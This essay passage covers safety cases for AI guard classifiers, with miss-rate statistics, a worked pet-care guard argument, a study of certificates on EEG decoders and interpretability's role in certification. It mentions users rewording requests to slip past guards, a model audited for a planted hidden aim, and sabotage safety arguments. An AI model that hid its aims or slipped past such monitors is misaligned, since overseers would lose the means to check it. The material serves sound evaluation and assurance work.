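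Live traffic has a different problem, because the mix of requests changes. Suppose a guard misses 0.02% of plainly worded harmful requests and 20% of those buried in long documents. If one harmful request in 1,000 is buried, the overall miss rate is 0.04%, well below the limit from 3,000 trials without a miss. If users later start pasting in documents and the buried share rises to 10%, the miss rate rises to 2%, even though the guard hasn't changed and the original calculation was correct for the original traffic.

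The guard itself can cause this shift, because users reword the requests it blocks. An evaluator who samples traffic from before the guard's release has no examples of how people respond to it.

### How a safety case is built

A test result needs an argument to connect it to the claim that a system is safe. A *safety case* sets out this argument and its evidence, for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries have since adopted it.

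Engineers start by identifying hazards, assessing the risk of each, deciding how to control it, and stating what level of risk is acceptable. They then divide the main claim ("this system is acceptably safe here") into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. At every step, they must explain why the evidence supports the claim and which assumptions that requires. They often draw the argument as a tree, and they keep it up to date until the system is retired.

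Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. One published template puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. They also object that work on most AI safety cases begins just before release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not only because it passed its test flights without crashing.

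The comparison with aircraft is limited because aircraft engineers choose the parts and know much of the physics, while AI developers choose the training procedure and then have to find out what the network learned. For that reason alone, the argument for an AI system may have to rely more on testing. Developers do still choose the training data, the guard's rules and who can change its threshold, and the argument should include these choices.

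OpenAI has moved some way towards this. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, though OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as layers of protection from research through internal use to public release. In a safety case, a guard classifier could support a claim about the blocking safeguards.

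Published safety cases that depend on interpretability are rare and hypothetical. In 2024 Anthropic sketched three possible arguments that a future model would not commit sabotage, one of which used mechanistic interpretability. The UK AI Security Institute templates that Feakins and colleagues discuss rely instead on the claim that a model lacks the skills for a cyberattack, or that outside controls would contain the model.

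*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future regulation. But according to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that writing safety cases has bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers similarly worry about "paper safety", where a team decides that a system is safe and then assembles a document to confirm it.

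### A worked argument for a guard

Suppose a pet-care company runs a chat assistant with a guard model. The company's main claim is that the guard lets through at most one in 1,000 requests for help poisoning an animal. The evidence below is invented, but each type was described earlier.

| Claim | Evidence | Unsupported step |
|---|---|---|
| The guard represents harm to animals | A probe on layer 20 has an AUROC of 0.98 on new requests | The probe may respond to wording |
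| The guard uses this information | Removing the probe's direction cuts correct "unsafe" verdicts from 100% to 15%, while random directions change almost nothing | The direction may combine harm with wording, and the remaining 15% have another cause |
| The guard responds to meaning, not to a keyword | A circuit combining "poisoning", "someone else's pet" and "how-to question" reproduces 80% of the score on 200 requests | Other circuits may fit equally well, and nobody has explained the remaining 20% |
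| The guard flags every request in a certain region | A proof covers every final activation in that region | Harmful requests may fall outside it |
| The guard misses at most 0.1% | It caught all 3,000 harmful requests in an independent sample of past traffic | Future requests may differ from past ones |

Only the last row supplies a failure rate, so deleting the other four would not change the statistical support for the main claim. The probe, the causal test and the circuit bear on whether the test result will hold for requests unlike those in the sample. If the guard responds to meaning, we have more reason to expect it to catch new wordings, but no accepted method converts that into a smaller upper limit on the miss rate.

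The certificate adds little to an estimate of the miss rate. The proof guarantees that any harmful request the guard misses has an activation outside the region, so the share of harmful requests outside the region is an upper limit on the miss rate. If 60 of the 3,000 sampled requests fell outside it, that limit would be 2%, even if the guard caught all 3,000. Counting the misses directly gives a better estimate and takes less work.

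A certificate would be more useful against a narrower hazard, the slight changes in activations that rounding can cause when the company moves the guard to different hardware or serving software. If the company could prove that no change below a certain size alters the verdict on any of the 3,000 requests, it could keep its test result after the move. It would still have to measure how large the changes are, because they build up through layers that the proof doesn't cover.

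Interpretability could help the company most by revealing a flaw in its argument. Suppose the causal test shows that the guard handles requests containing the word "poison" differently from the rest. The company checks its sample of 3,000 requests and finds that 2,900 contain the word and 100 don't. The guard caught all 3,000, but 100 requests with no misses support an upper limit of only about 3% on the miss rate for requests without the word. The company therefore knows less about requests such as "what could I put in his food so he doesn't wake up?" than it appeared to from the full sample, and it can now collect more of them.

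### A valid certificate for the wrong property

A proof can also be correct and irrelevant. Bindra (2026), in *When Certificates Fail*, studied brain-computer interfaces, which read electrical signals from a person's scalp and work out which of four movements the person is imagining. The main network, EEGNet, had only 2,484 parameters. Bindra trained and tested it on recordings from nine people and computed a number L that limits how strongly the network can amplify a change in its input. The certificate was

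change in output ≤ L × size of the disturbance

It held for all nine people at every size tested. But when Bindra chose disturbances of size 0.25 or less to cause errors, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 33.7%. Guessing would give 25%. At a maximum size of 1, accuracy was about 3%.

The example probe from earlier has the same problem. Its weights (2, −1) have a length of about 2.24, so moving any activation by a distance of 1 changes the raw score by at most about 2.24. The activation (1.5, 0.5) has a raw score of 1.5, so a drop of 2.24 would stop the probe firing.

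L is an upper limit on amplification, so the inequality is mathematically guaranteed and would hold even for a network with random weights. Passing the certificate check at every size is therefore no evidence that the decoder works.

Bindra also checked a more relevant property, whether a correct answer stays correct. The check requires the network's lead for the right answer over the runner-up to exceed about √2 × L × the size of the disturbance. No answer met this condition for any disturbance larger than zero. An assessor who asked for this second certificate would have received no assurance, but would have been much better off than with false assurance.

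The second check was too strict to be informative, though. An attack with disturbances of at most 0.05 lowered accuracy by only 5.7 points, but none of the answers that stayed correct qualified for a certificate. Multiplying the limits for each layer probably made L far too large, a known problem in proofs about deeper networks.

Two older kinds of decoder also lost 33.5 and 24.4 points at the same attack size, which shows that they were fragile too. But they had no certificates, so their losses don't establish Bindra's claim that the gap between certificate and performance is independent of architecture.

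The tests without an attacker may matter more to a regulator. EEGNet's performance fell by 24.5 points when some electrode channels were lost at a moderate setting, and by 30.9 points under strong random noise. An assessor needs to know which of these disturbances patients will encounter before deciding what a certificate should cover. Certifying against the wrong disturbances would be like proving that a guard's score changes smoothly when the requirement is that it flags harmful requests.

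### Whether explanation can support certification

Some researchers want to use interpretability to provide guarantees over bounded domains. They would find the mechanism behind a fault, change it, and prove that, for every input in a stated set, the change removes the fault and leaves everything else intact. They don't expect a proof that a model will never cause harm. An engineer can prove that a lift's doors stay shut between floors without proving that the lift will never break down.

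Many circuits can fit the same behaviour, but for this goal an auditor can use any circuit that provably matches the guard on every input in the domain. All such circuits make the same predictions there.

But no one can write down the full set of possible harmful requests. A proof might cover every way of filling the blanks in a fixed template, yet a user could add a sentence and produce a request it doesn't cover. Thousands of such proofs would still miss most of what people type. Some important properties can be defined exactly, such as "no answer reaches the user until the guard has returned a verdict", but these concern ordinary software, and engineers can verify them without examining the network's internals. Proof looks more realistic for a guard that checks an agent's commands, if the agent can choose only from a short list with limited settings.

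Barez and colleagues more modestly treat interpretability as one methodology among many. In a safety case, its results would support the tests and the process, not replace them. This fits the current rules, which allow such evidence even where they don't require it.

It is difficult to decide how much weight the evidence deserves. Suppose tests and a circuit analysis each miss a certain fault 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If both depend on the same flawed set of harmful examples, the figure could stay close to 10%, and the second method would add almost nothing. Researchers often build the probe, the causal test and the circuit from the same examples. A clear diagram may also persuade an assessor more than it should, and Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of the field. A company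 can reduce this problem by giving the analysis to a separate team with separate data and asking that team to look for faults instead of confirmation.

The third position is to rely on tests and process alone, as regulators largely do today. Tests apply to any model and give results that an outsider can repeat. Testing has also revealed many of the known faults in classifiers. For example, rewriting prompts was enough to show that some probes were responding to phrasing.

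However, passing a test is weak evidence about rare failures that people are actively looking for, and two networks with the same test results can behave differently on the next request. A controlled process doesn't solve this problem, because a team can document every training run without learning what the network responds to. Someone also has to think of the right test, and access to a model's internals can help with that. In the exercise described earlier, in which a model had a hidden aim, auditors who could read the model's activations as text succeeded at least four times as often as those with other tools.

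That trial covered only one planted aim in one model, and the auditors with the better tool still failed most of the time. A certifying body could run the same kind of trial on safety classifiers. It would plant known faults, give two teams the same time and budget, let only one team see the activations, and count how many faults each team finds.
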